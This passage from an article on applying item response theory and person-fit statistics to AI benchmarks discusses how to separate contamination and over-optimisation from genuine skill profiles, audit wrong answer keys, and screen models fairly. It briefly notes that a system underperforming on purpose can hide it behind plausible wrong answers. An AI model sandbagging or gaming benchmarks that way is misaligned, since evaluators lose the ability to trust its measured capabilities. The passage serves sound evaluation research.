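The other danger is that an extra ability may represent something other than a skill. In the poker study, Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest accuracy of the seven models, at 27%, but the highest estimated ability on items where the right move was to call, which means matching an opponent's bet. Sattiraju explains that it called indiscriminately. It was right whenever calling was correct, and it ranked last on every other kind of move.

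Contamination can look like a skill in the same way. Suppose a second system has an ability of −2 in both diagrams and algebra, but its training data included seven of the ten algebra items with their answers. It recalls those seven and has a 5% chance of getting each of the other three right, so it gets about 7.1 algebra items right. The uncontaminated algebra specialist gets about 7.3. A two-ability model would estimate the contaminated system's algebra ability at about 1.9 and show no misfit. If the algebra items varied in difficulty, some misfit might remain, but only if the system had memorised harder items and missed easier ones.

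Better fit is therefore weak evidence that an added ability is real. Hardy and colleagues randomly reassigned items to benchmarks and found that flexible models could still fit well. Of the six structures they compared, the most flexible best reproduced the correlations between items, but its AUC on withheld answers was only 0.77. When Sattiraju shuffled the labels in one of the poker groupings, the meaningless groups still produced about half of the improvement in fit. Predicting withheld answers is a stricter test, but an added ability that reflected only a leaked group of items would pass it too, because success on some leaked items predicts success on the others. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) uses this test on a safety benchmark and cautions that extra dimensions "do not by themselves name the constructs".

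Some psychometric models add a dimension to represent a disturbance. *Robust estimation of the latent trait in graded response models* describes extra dimensions for running out of time and for careless answering. Braeken and van Laar (2025) propose a related approach in *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion*. The analyst specifies a kind of aberrant pattern, such as random answering, and estimates it as a separate component during calibration so that these respondents don't distort the item difficulties. But the analyst would still need information from outside the response pattern to know whether such a component represents a disturbance or a skill.

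## When do differences in training data count as skill, and when as contamination?

An unusual response pattern may reflect what the respondent has had a chance to learn. A pupil whose class spent a month on fractions and skipped geometry may solve hard fraction items and miss easy geometry items, even if the pupil didn't cheat and the test has no faults. An AI system's training data can produce the same kind of pattern, but those data may contain anything from textbooks to the test items themselves, and only some of this material resembles a school lesson.

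### How lessons change a response pattern

Harnisch and Linn (1981), in *Analysis of Item Response Patterns. Questionable Test Data and Dissimilar Curriculum Practices*, compared eight indices of unusual response patterns on a mathematics test and a reading test taken by about 2,100 fourth-grade pupils in 110 randomly chosen schools. Schools in different parts of the state had very different values on the caution index, a relative of the Guttman count. Harnisch and Linn suggested that some regions' curricula matched the test less well than others', and that such an index could help find schools with a weaker match.

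Bracey and Rudner (1992), in *Person-Fit Statistics: High Potential and Many Unanswered Questions*, point out that Harnisch and Linn gave no evidence that the curriculum was the cause rather than one of several other explanations. They find better evidence in a 1982 study by Tatsuoka and Tatsuoka, in which students learned to add positive and negative numbers by one of two methods and then took a test of addition and subtraction. The two groups' average scores did not differ significantly, but their person-fit values did. The teaching method seems to have affected which items the students got right more than how many.

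The Dutch psychologist Henk van der Flier, who devised the U3 statistic, applied similar reasoning to cultures in 1982. He treated a deviant response pattern as a sign that a person's score might not be comparable with scores from another culture.

The time since a course ended can matter too. *A Comparative Study of Curriculum Effects on the Stability of IRT* (Cook, Eignor and Taft, 1985) examined a biology test taken by two groups of American high-school students. The spring group was just finishing the course, and most of the autumn group had finished it 6 to 18 months earlier. The researchers wanted to equate a new form of the test with an old one, that is, to find which scores on the two forms are equivalent. The method relies on items that appear in both forms, and it works only if those items keep their relative difficulty.

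An autumn group had taken the old form. *A Comparative Study of the Effects of Recency of Instruction* (1988), the journal version of the study, reports that the results differed widely depending on whether the new form's data came from the spring or the autumn group. In a follow-up, *The Effects on IRT and Conventional Achievement Test Equating Results* (1988), Cook, Eignor and Schmitt call the results that mixed spring and autumn students unacceptable. The groups also differed in overall ability, so forgetting may not be the only cause. Still, a student from one group could misfit on a scale calibrated on the other without having done anything wrong.

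Teaching probably has a modest effect on item difficulty for most school topics. Yoon, Burstein and Gold, in *Assessing the Content Validity of Teachers' Reports of Content Coverage*, compared classes that the same Californian mathematics teachers taught in 1988 and 1989. When a teacher skipped a topic in the first year and taught it in the second, success rates on its items differed by five percentage points on average. For a few topics, such as comparing fractions, the difference was more than 20 points between a year when the teacher taught the topic and a year when the teacher only reviewed it or assumed students knew it.

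On the Rasch scale, a rise in correct answers from 50% to 55% is equivalent to making an item 0.2 units easier, and a rise from 50% to 70% is equivalent to about 0.85 units. The averages are more reliable than the largest differences, because the largest differences come from a long list of topics and the classes changed from year to year. Language models can also differ far more in their training data than pupils in one school system, who share much of their education.

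### Topics that models barely know

Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, tested 30 open-weight language models on 8,640 French questions from a free quiz website. The questions covered 288 topics, with 30 questions per topic spread across three levels (beginner, confirmed and expert). On average, the models got 60% of the beginner questions right, 52% of the confirmed ones and 48% of the expert ones, so the human labels predicted difficulty for models to some extent.

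A question's topic could matter more than its difficulty. Ministral-8B, for example, scored 27 points lower on music than on history. All 30 models knew the diameter of a golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India, but only four knew what is on the pin that Katniss receives from a merchant in *The Hunger Games*. A model with this mix of knowledge could misfit a scale calibrated on quiz players by solving expert questions on history and missing beginner questions on pop music.

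Mosolova and Seddah then asked five French speakers to answer questions on the six topics that were easiest for the models and the six that were hardest. The models did better than the people on the easiest topics and worse on the hardest. On the hardest topics, the people's success rate fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models' rate stayed close to 25% at all three levels, about what guessing among four options would produce. Mosolova and Seddah conclude that models and people do not share a difficulty scale.

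The flat line is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose these topics for the models' low average scores. With an average near 25%, the success rate has little room to fall between levels. The five people might also have produced a flat line on the topics they knew least about. The more informative result is that people could answer many questions on topics where the models were nearly guessing, though a pilot with five people can't show how large the difference is.

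Poor coverage in the training data is a likely explanation for the models' weaker results on some topics. Encyclopedias and textbooks repeat historical facts more often than details from films, and the models also did worse on recent questions than on historical ones. Two models improved when they could search the web. But Mosolova and Seddah do not report whether success on a topic rose with its frequency in a model's training data, which would be a more direct test. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and today's leading systems probably know more about these topics.

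### From the textbook to the answer key

The quiz website was public, so the questions may have been in some models' training data. Mosolova and Seddah found only 214 mentions of the site in one large collection of web text. They also take the models' moderate scores as a sign, though not proof, that leakage was limited. A model could answer a question about Auroville correctly after training on either an encyclopedia article or the quiz's answer sheet.

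Suppose a test includes this question: a baker sells 12 trays of eight rolls and has 15 left, so how many did she start with? The answer is 111. A model's training data could help it answer in several ways.

| What the training data contain | Invented example | Where the benefit should carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The topic | A textbook chapter on multiplication and addition | Most problems that need this arithmetic |
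| The same type of task | Thousands of other word problems with solutions | New word problems of a similar form |
| A paraphrase of the item | A florist sells 12 bunches of eight tulips and has 15 tulips left | The test item and its near copies |
| The item itself | The baker's problem with the answer 111 | Possibly only the test item |

The boundaries are gradual. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that falls between the first two rows. It scores a sample of ten million documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a classifier to predict these scores for the whole pool, and trains a language model on the highest-ranked documents. Even these documents were only moderately similar to the benchmark examples (about 0.5), so most were not copies. However, the method would also rank a leaked copy highly if the pool contained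 one.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied the case in the second row. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test's tasks in training, such as adding question-and-answer examples. They say this is "not a malpractice", unlike training on the test's own items. It can still make comparisons between models misleading.

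The researchers tested 56 base models, which are models not yet tuned to act as assistants. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, those from after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, with about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models' lead was about half a point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant.

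The newer models could also have led because they had memorised test items. To examine this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, which normally don't show the model the answer options. The software instead checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this form, newer models had no significant lead, but they had a large one when the researchers listed the options and presented the same questions as multiple choice. Memorised answers should have helped in both forms, so practice with multiple choice is a better explanation. The same explanation probably applies to MMLU, which is also multiple choice, but this experiment provides little evidence about GSM8K.

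The GSM8K result also doesn't show what the older models learned from the practice. Working through 600,000 mathematics problems teaches the style of the questions, but probably some mathematics as well, so the older models may have caught up partly because they became better at mathematics.

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) used a method that teaches models much less new content. They first trained each model on one test question with its answer, then let it practise on the other questions without the answers, rewarding it for giving its own most frequent answer to each question. This reward can make a model more consistent, but it provides no outside information about which answers are right.

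In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained further for mathematical reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. These scores came from different papers, so differences in testing may explain part of the gap. After Wang and Heckel's procedure, the gap almost disappeared, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's outputs, kept its advantage. The extra training therefore seems to have taught that model something lasting, while many of the others had mostly learned to show what the original could already do.

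Paraphrases are harder to classify. A model could solve the florist's problem by recognising that it has the same structure as the baker's, which takes some understanding, or simply by associating 12, 8 and 15 with the answer 111. Changing the numbers would help to show which. If the florist sells 14 bunches of six tulips and has nine left, the answer is 93, and a model that still answers 111 has memorised the old answer.

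Searching for identical text is not enough to keep paraphrases of benchmark items out of training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 items from existing benchmarks for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. The paper's stated reason is that close paraphrases make it difficult to separate gains in capability from memorisation.

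People mostly agree about the last row when the exposure is deliberate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) classes deliberately training on benchmark datasets as manipulation. In its mathematical model of a leaderboard, a developer who trains on a dataset can reach first place on it. But a model may learn more than the answers, even from exact items. If it sees a thousand algebra items with full solutions, it may learn algebra, just as pupils learn from old exam papers.

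### Where skill ends

The contents of the training data cannot settle whether a model's success reflects skill. A better test is to give the model fresh items, which it has not seen in training either directly or as close paraphrases. If it does equally well on fresh items of the same kind and difficulty, its success is a skill for that purpose. If it succeeds only on items it has seen, its score is a misleading measure of that skill.

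Under this definition, contamination and skill can occur together, because a model may have seen an item that it could have solved anyway. If a model solves 90% of the public items and 85% of comparable fresh ones, its public score is only slightly inflated, even though the public items may well be in its training data. If it solved only 40% of the fresh items, it would still have some skill, but the 40% would be a better estimate of that skill than the 90%.

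The criterion also separates the algebra specialist from the weak system that had memorised seven of the ten algebra items, which a two-ability model could not do. On ten new algebra items of the same difficulty, the specialist would again solve about 7.3 and the contaminated system about 0.5.

Fresh items differ from items that an evaluator holds out of only one stage of training. Wang and Heckel split a mathematics benchmark in half, trained models further on one half and tested them on both. The models did almost equally well on each, which is good evidence that the further training had not merely fitted them to the questions in the first half. But the whole benchmark was public, and a model that had memorised it during its original training would also do equally well on both halves.

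Evaluators must also decide what "the same kind" means. *GDPevo* (2026), a set of business tasks for testing whether AI agents learn from practice, illustrates the problem. An agent may improve only by reusing a template if the practice tasks demonstrate the exact procedure that the test requires. But when practice and test have nothing in common, a lack of improvement doesn't show that the agent cannot learn. *GDPevo* therefore spreads rules over several practice tasks and combines them in new ways in the test.

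A version of the baker's problem with one number changed is likewise too similar to the original to show much about word problems in general, and a geometry proof is too different. Other problems that need a multiplication followed by an addition, in different situations and wordings, would be a reasonable choice. Testing whether a model can do a bakery's accounts would need a broader set.

### One exam format, one fact

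A model trained heavily for one exam's format is hard to classify because the answer depends on how its scores will be used. The newer models' advantage on ARC and HellaSwag would probably carry over to fresh multiple-choice questions, so it counts as a skill for someone predicting results on other multiple-choice tests. But the advantage disappeared when the options were not listed, so it is not evidence that newer models know more science or have more common sense. Evidence for that would have to come from fresh questions that test the same knowledge in other formats.

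Unfamiliarity with a format can also hide a skill. Wang and Heckel tested models on diagnosing patients from their medical history, physical examination, laboratory results and imaging reports. Base models scored poorly, but after practice with the task their accuracy was comparable to that of human doctors. The first score is more useful to a hospital that plans to use a model as it is, and the second to one that can adapt the model beforehand.

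Facts are another hard case because trivia questions test memory. A model can't deduce what is on Katniss's pin, so the fact must have appeared in its training data, and it makes little difference whether the source was the novel or a fan website. If the source was the quiz's answer sheet, the model has still learned the fact. Asking the question in another form would at least show whether it has learned more than a fixed sequence of words. When Mosolova and Seddah asked 3,300 questions in six languages, some models gave inconsistent answers to the same question, even in languages they had been trained on.

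The larger problem is that the score may not represent what it is supposed to. Suppose a geography test asks for 20 of the world's roughly 195 capitals, and a pupil who has seen the test learns only those 20. The pupil does know them, but a score of 100% suggests knowledge of nearly all capitals, when the true figure is about 10%. The pupil would miss fresh questions about other capitals. A leaked trivia benchmark can mislead in the same way, because its 30 questions on a topic are meant to represent many others.

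Sometimes the test covers everything that matters. If a driving school expects its students to recognise 50 road signs and tests them on all 50, it has no other signs to use as fresh items. A student who has memorised all 50 has learned what the school wanted, as long as they also recognise the signs on the road.

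## What evidence separates an anomaly from a different skill profile?

A right answer looks the same whether a system worked it out or remembered it. Mistakes in the answer key can help to tell the two apart. In one GSM8K problem, Sasha scores 14 points in a basketball game and Julie scores four fewer. In the next game, Sasha scores six fewer than Julie did in the first. Sasha's total is 14 + 4 = 18, but the answer key lists 14. A system that can do the arithmetic should answer 18 and be marked wrong, while one that has memorised the key will answer 14.

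In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) developed a way to find such mistakes from models' answers alone. They then checked which models gave the mistaken answers.

### How answers reveal a wrong key

Land and Bikel tested 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three contain mathematics and science questions. The other four are preference benchmarks, in which each item shows a request with two or more replies and the key names the best one. They dropped items on which the most common answer was tied or invalid, and items on which all the models that write answers gave the same one. They fitted the remaining 19,164 items with the four-parameter formula that Zhou and colleagues used.

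In that formula, c is the chance that a very weak model gives the keyed answer, and d is the chance that a very strong one does. On a sound item, d should be close to 1. If strong models keep giving a different answer, the estimate of d falls, which may mean that the key is wrong.

Most estimates of d cluster at 0 or 1, making them too crude to rank suspicious items, so Land and Bikel fit each item twice. As ability increases, the curve rises from c to 1 when d is fixed at 1 and falls from c to 0 when d is fixed at 0. They compute the average log-likelihood per model for each fit and subtract the rising curve's value from the falling curve's. A positive result means the keyed answer becomes less likely as models get stronger.

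Suppose 20 models answer an item with two options. The ten weaker models guess, and five of them match the key. None of the ten stronger models matches it. A falling curve can fit this pattern closely, with an average log-likelihood of about −0.35. The best-fitting rising curve is flat at 25% and gives about −0.56, so the indicator, the difference between them, is about +0.2. If all ten stronger models had matched the key, the indicator would be about −0.2. If the item were too hard for everyone and both groups guessed, the indicator would be about 0. The indicator can therefore distinguish an item with a wrong key from a very hard one.

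Of the 200 items with the highest values, 95% had wrong answer keys, not counting items with more than one defensible answer. Counting how often the ten strongest models missed each item did almost as well, at 91.5%, so most of the signal comes from strong models choosing answers that differ from the key. The language model GPT-5.4 decided which keys were wrong after reading other models' arguments for and against them, so the 95% depends partly on its judgement, although the researchers also reviewed the most suspicious items by hand.

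The method needs a fairly large panel of models. Precision among the top 100 items was 98% with all 114, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

A positive value can also come from a good trick question. Land and Bikel treated all the answer keys in the expert-written GPQA Diamond as correct, yet the indicator flagged six of the 165 items. On these items, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones converged on a tempting wrong option. A wrong key can produce the same responses, so someone has to read the question to tell the two cases apart.

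### Specialised reward models and one outlier

Six of the 114 models were reward models, which score other systems' replies, usually to help train those systems. Land and Bikel held the item properties fixed, estimated each model's ability separately on 32 groups of items, and subtracted the model's own average. The reward models did better than their averages on preference benchmarks and worse on mathematics, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability across the panel.

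This looks like ordinary specialisation because the deviations are modest, the reward models share them, and these models are designed to compare replies. But a model that is half a unit above its average on one kind of item and half a unit below it on another has a gap of one unit, which could be enough to flag it on an 80-item test.

The other finding concerns only one of the six, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B. On preference items that the indicator flagged, it chose the keyed reply 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Most of these items offer two replies, so guessing would match the key about half the time. On the factual and mathematical items, the reward models did not match wrong keys unusually often.

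Skill at judging replies cannot easily explain the 78%, because a better judge should reject more of the wrong keys. Success on hard items is weaker evidence of contamination, because both skill and leaked answers make it more likely. Suppose, using invented rates, that a strong uncontaminated system solves 80% of the hard items and one that has memorised the key gets 95% of them. A success is 1.2 times as likely from the contaminated system. If the key is wrong, the uncontaminated system might match it 20% of the time and the contaminated one still 95%, so a match is almost five times as likely from the contaminated system. Three independent successes on hard items would multiply the odds of contamination by 1.7, while three independent matches with wrong keys would multiply them by more than 100.

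Success on hard items may be weaker evidence of an anomaly than success on easy ones because, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues, hard items circulate less widely and so leak less often.

A model can also match a wrong key because it has learned the rule that produced the error. One of the benchmarks, RM-Bench, often pairs a very short keyed reply with a detailed reply that contains a planted mistake. In one item, the task is to write a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The keyed reply only restates the task in a sentence, while the rejected reply contains a working program. A reward model trained on data built by the same rule might prefer the short reply without having seen the item. An arbitrary error, such as 14 points instead of 18, is harder to learn this way.

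Land and Bikel consider two explanations for the outlier. The model's training data may have accidentally included benchmark items, or its developers may have over-optimised for the benchmarks, for example by generating training data that resembles them or by choosing the model version that scored best on them.

The known facts about the model's development fit either explanation. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe collecting 40 million preference pairs from over 40 public sources and training on 26 million of them. The training pairs could easily have included benchmark items. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also evaluated their models on seven benchmarks, including all four preference benchmarks that Land and Bikel used, so the results could have influenced which version of their model they preferred.

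Either route would lead the model to choose the keyed answer, so we cannot tell from its responses which one it took. Searching the training data for the flagged items could help, but Skywork has not released the data for this generation of models. Land and Bikel therefore call the 78% a screening signal, not proof.

### Six checks, in order

A test may contain few wrong answer keys, so an evaluator usually needs other evidence. The table lists six checks and the result to expect from each possible cause. The checks that take the least effort come first, partly because scoring faults would distort the later ones.

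| Check | Scoring fault or wrong key | Luck | Leaked items | Different skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the failed easy answers | Refusals, cut-off replies, or right answers marked wrong | Unrelated slips | Real mistakes | Real mistakes, often of one kind |
| 2. Check the answer keys | Some keys are wrong | Matches wrong keys only by chance | Matches wrong keys unusually often | Rejects wrong keys about as often as its peers |
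| 3. Repeat the runs | Surprises recur | Surprises change | Surprises recur | Surprises recur |
| 4. Re-estimate difficulty on similar systems | Misfit remains unless they share the fault | Misfit remains | Misfit remains unless they saw the items | Misfit shrinks or disappears |
| 5. Predict one half of the items from the other | Works if the fault affects a whole topic | Fails | Works if a whole topic leaked | Works |
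| 6. Test fresh and reworded items | Failures continue until someone fixes the fault | Surprises disappear | Hard successes drop | Strengths and weaknesses remain |

The checks require the model's answer to every item. In *Position*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain that leaderboards do not consistently release these answers. They are building OpenEval, a public repository for them.

Reading a model's failed answers to easy items can change its score considerably. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark on making programs run faster, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.4% across all 32 tasks, counting as failures three that it apparently refused. On the other 29 it scored 65.6%. An evaluator should also read some of the successes, since grading software that rejects right answers may also accept wrong ones. Reading cannot reliably expose deliberate underperformance, because a system that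 fails on purpose can write a plausible wrong answer. If it fails every item of a certain kind, the later checks may not distinguish this from a lack of skill either.

The first answer keys to check are those for items with surprising results and items that Land and Bikel's indicator flags. The wording is also worth checking. In *BenchMarker*, models tended to have lower accuracy on items with two or more writing errors, so a poorly written item may explain a failure even when its key is right. The indicator fails if most strong models have memorised the same wrong key, because they will all match it and the item will look sound.

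Repeated runs can help distinguish skill from lucky guessing. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, collected 20 answers from each model to each item. A model guessing independently among four options each time would get 15 or more right only about four times in a million. But some models guess in a regular way, such as always choosing option C, so a lucky guess is repeated in every run. Shuffling the options between runs exposes this. Repeated runs cannot distinguish skill from memorising a leaked answer, because a memorised answer is also stable.

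Whether a response pattern looks anomalous can depend on which similar systems are used to judge item difficulty. Hu and colleagues ranked six models from weakest to strongest and flagged items on which success did not rise in that order, allowing for chance. On GSM8K, they flagged 3.8% of items with Qwen2.5 models, 8.9% with Qwen3 models, and 28.1% with a mixture of families. Evaluators should therefore choose the comparison group before seeing the result, because their choice could make a misfit appear or disappear.

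The evaluator randomly splits each topic's items in half, estimates the system's strengths on one half, and predicts its answers to the other. If separate abilities for each topic predict these answers better than one overall ability does, the profile is more than noise. Land and Bikel ran a related check on their whole panel by hiding a random tenth of the answers. Their model predicted the hidden answers with an average error (log-loss) of 0.271, against 0.339 for a method that used only each item's overall success rate. This shows that the fitted model works in general, but it is weak evidence about any particular system's profile. To test that profile, the evaluator has to check the predictions for that system topic by topic. A system that had memorised a whole topic's items would also pass this check.

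### Fresh and reworded items

The last check takes the most work because someone has to write the new items and make sure they are about as hard as the old ones. It also addresses the central question most directly, because a skill, unlike a memorised answer, should carry over to new items.

In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng tested the method on models with known contamination, using published results for small Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark items. For each model, they subtracted its accuracy on reworded items from its accuracy on the originals. They then subtracted the same difference for an uncontaminated version of the model, in case the rewording had changed the items' difficulty.

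Eight models trained on the original test items scored 18.7 percentage points higher on those items than expected from this comparison. Two control models, trained only on the benchmark's training set, scored 1.2 points lower than expected. The method flagged six of the eight contaminated models and neither control. Two controls are too few to establish how often it would flag an uncontaminated model.

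The comparison with a clean model is essential because rewording can make test items harder. Clean models lost about 21 points on reworded items from HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, so an evaluator who didn't correct for the added difficulty would have wrongly flagged them all.

Rewording also fails if the model has seen the reworded version. Eight other models had trained on the rewordings, and they showed no advantage on the original items over the rewordings (−9.1 points). When Xiao and Cheng compared the rewordings with newly written items, the same models had a 33.4-point advantage on the rewordings. Using both reworded and newly written items is therefore safer.

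Xiao and Cheng then examined 47 public models on four benchmarks, 188 combinations in all. Only three combinations showed a clear advantage on the original items over both the reworded and the new ones. The largest was for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, at 16.4 points over the reworded items and 6.1 over the new ones. However, the baseline was the median public model, so if most of the models had been trained on a benchmark, the method would treat their shared advantage as normal.

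*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a similar comparison of more recent models, using 89 programming tasks with slightly changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the changed tasks are harder, and there was no clean model to check this against.

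The original tasks came from the DeepSWE benchmark. According to Epoch AI, they were written from scratch and never added to the software projects concerned, which limits leakage. Over-optimisation for this style of task is therefore a plausible explanation for any part of the drop not due to difficulty.

Even entirely new test items can give misleading results. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes new items whose structure is so common in training data that a model can skip the reasoning they are meant to test.

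Sometimes a model's output is more direct evidence that the model has seen a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* let four base models keep writing after they had answered a question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a problem from HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and then wrote out the next four problems in order with their reference solutions. It even reproduced the misspelling "examble". Over many such runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval's problems with their solutions and 85% of the questions and answers in the science benchmark OpenBookQA, none of which were in its input.

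Such copying is much stronger evidence of exposure than any pattern of right and wrong answers. But some items are so similar that a model can write one after seeing another. WinoGrande consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, and all four models reproduced 13% to 14% of it, including the two that reproduced little else. A model may also know an item without writing it out, so the absence of copying does not rule out exposure.

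Exposure to benchmark items also doesn't show how much a model's score has risen. *Excess Separability* cites research in which models memorised items without using them to answer. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counted every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average score over 20 benchmark entries fell from 85.2 to 68.6. That penalty is probably too harsh, because the model may have been able to solve some of those items anyway.

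A developer's statement that it removed all test items from the training data is weaker evidence. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that the data may still contain paraphrases of the questions, discussions of them, and text generated by other models that had seen them.

### From flag to verdict

Suppose a model called Alder takes a test with 40 easy chart-reading items (difficulty −1), 20 hard algebra items and 20 hard probability items (both +1). The test makers estimated these difficulties from people's answers. The table shows Alder's results as the evaluators work through the checks.

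| Stage | Charts | Algebra | Probability | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scoring | 14 of 40 | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 | −8.6 |
| After correcting the scoring and the keys | 24 of 40 | 15 of 20 | 12 of 17 | −5.1 |
| Same answers, with difficulties from similar systems | 24 of 40 | 15 of 20 | 12 of 17 | −1.1 |
| Fresh items | 25 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 11 of 40 | |

The evaluators start with the 26 failed chart items. In ten cases Alder wrote a correct answer such as "40 per cent", but the software accepted only "40". The other 16 answers contain real mistakes, mostly from reading the wrong bar in a crowded chart.

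The evaluators then check the answer key and find three errors, all on probability items. Alder gave the incorrect keyed answer each time. Similar systems give the keyed answer on these items in about 20% of attempts, so such a system would match all three less than 1% of the time if its errors are unrelated. The evaluators suspect a leak in probability and remove the three items. Alder's l_z is now −5.1, still far below the cutoff. Nearly all the surprising answers recur in ten repeated runs, so luck does not explain them.

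Next, the evaluators re-estimate the difficulties using systems similar to Alder and get 0.3 for the chart items, −0.5 for the algebra items and 1.0 for the probability items. Alder's l_z rises to −1.1, which is unremarkable. If the evaluators had relied on l_z alone, they would have cleared Alder, even though it solved 12 probability items and the new difficulties predict only about eight.

Splitting the items into halves does not distinguish an anomaly from a different skill profile either. Alder solves eight of ten algebra items in one half and seven of ten in the other. It solves six of eight probability items in the first half and six of nine in the second. The profile is consistent across the halves, but it would also be if all the probability items had leaked.

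The evaluators therefore reword the 17 remaining probability items without changing the numbers. Alder solves 11 of them, so it would have passed if the test had stopped there. They then write 40 new items for each topic. Alder solves 73% of the algebra items and 63% of the chart items, close to its earlier rates of 75% and 60%, but it solves 28% of the probability items, down from 71%. Similar systems do equally well on the old and new probability items, so the new ones are not harder.

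The evaluators conclude that Alder is strong in algebra and weak at reading charts, though less weak than the first scoring suggested. Its original probability score is misleading, so they report the 28% instead. Over-optimisation could explain the drop, but the drop and the three matched errors together make leaked items the more likely explanation.

Most of Alder's misfit was unrelated to the leak. If it had solved only five of the 17 probability items, the number expected from its result on the fresh items, its l_z on the human scale would still have been −3.9.

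## Does screening for misfit penalise new kinds of systems?

Most of Alder's misfit came from being unlike the people who supplied the item difficulties. A screen for misfit could therefore penalise a system merely for being new. An evaluator might distrust or exclude a flagged system. Test makers might delete items whose difficulty for systems doesn't match the usual ranking, which could be the items a new design is good at. They might also choose later test items by a difficulty scale that doesn't suit the system.

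### The majority defines what is normal

Strugatski and Alexandron mixed the same 20 runs of each chatbot with 380, 180 or 60 students, so that the chatbot made up 5%, 10% or 25% of the group. At 5%, every chatbot stood out on all four person-fit statistics. At 10%, the only exception they report is ZU3 for Gemini. At 25%, most of the differences were no longer significant, and ZU3 did not separate any chatbot from the students on either exam. The plain count of Guttman errors was the most robust, and still separated ChatGPT and Claude from the students in chemistry.

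The chatbots' answers were the same throughout, and the smaller number of students explains little of the change. If the chatbots had stood out from 60 students as clearly as from 380, the test statistic would have fallen by only about 12%, and every difference would have stayed significant. A better explanation is that the statistics use an order of difficulty based on all the respondents, including the chatbots.

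For example, students in Zeinfeld and colleagues' later study had success rates of 83% on chemistry item 14 and 55% on item 20, while the chatbots' rates were 46% and 100%. In a group with 5% chatbots, item 14 looks easier by 24 percentage points. With 25% chatbots, the gap is about 8 points. Above 34%, item 20 looks easier, so a chatbot that solves it and misses item 14 no longer makes a Guttman error.

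So whether a system misfits depends partly on how many similar systems are in the reference population. The first system of a new kind has almost no influence on the scale, but the hundredth may fit well because the earlier ones have shifted it. Many models on the Open LLM Leaderboard derive from the same few base models. If a calibration counts every variant as a separate respondent, the family with the most variants has the most influence on the estimated difficulty of the items.

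### Excluding a flagged system

In the earlier example of 4,000 invented models, an evaluator who excluded every flagged model would remove 120 contaminated models and 703 clean ones, 570 of them with unusual profiles.

Researchers who compute person fit for AI systems have not treated misfit alone as a reason to exclude them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to re-examine a model, and Luo and colleagues recommend robustness tests for medical models with unusual patterns. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong calculated person fit for both the human and the generated records but removed none because of it. None of these studies describes a leaderboard or regulator that excludes models for misfit. The harm is therefore possible but undocumented here, although an organisation could apply such a rule without publishing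 it.

Human testing has a similar fairness problem. Strugatski and Alexandron warn that legitimate conditions such as learning disabilities can also produce misfit. A pupil with dyslexia, for example, might solve hard equations but misread easy word problems. A school that treated the resulting flag as proof of cheating would punish the pupil for the disability.

The comparison between pupils and AI systems is limited. A wrongly accused pupil can lose a university place, whereas wrongly rejecting an AI system mainly harms its developer and the people who could have used it. AI systems are also much easier to retest, because an evaluator can give a model hundreds of new items without tiring it. Evaluators therefore have less excuse for acting on a flag alone.

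The remedy differs too. A school may give a dyslexic pupil extra time because a mathematics exam is not supposed to measure reading speed. But a buyer may need to know that a system is weak at reading charts, so a fair test of a new system must measure that weakness correctly and include it in the score.

### Deleting items that disagree with the ranking

A new system can also be disadvantaged before anyone computes its person fit, if the test makers have deleted items that suit it. Luo and colleagues' medical study included a screen that could have this effect. For each topic, they used factor analysis to find the single factor that best explained their panel's answers. They kept an item only if its loading (its correlation with that factor) was above 0.30, the level at which an item shares 9% of its variance with the factor. They therefore dropped every item with a negative loading, however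 strong.

The screen kept 645 of the 1,100 items. It kept 55 to 69 of the 100 items in most topics, but only 31 in communication and interpersonal skills. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the variety of skills the topic covers. If they are right, many of the deleted communication items may have been sound questions about different skills.

Deleting misfitting items is meant to give a cleaner scale. The fitted models predicted 81.2% of withheld answers correctly with all the items and 83.3% with the screened items. However, each version was apparently tested on withheld items from its own set. The screened set contains the items that agree best with one another, so its answers should be easier to predict even if the ability estimates are no better. The screen also seems to have used the answers of all 71 AI models, including those whose answers the researchers later predicted.

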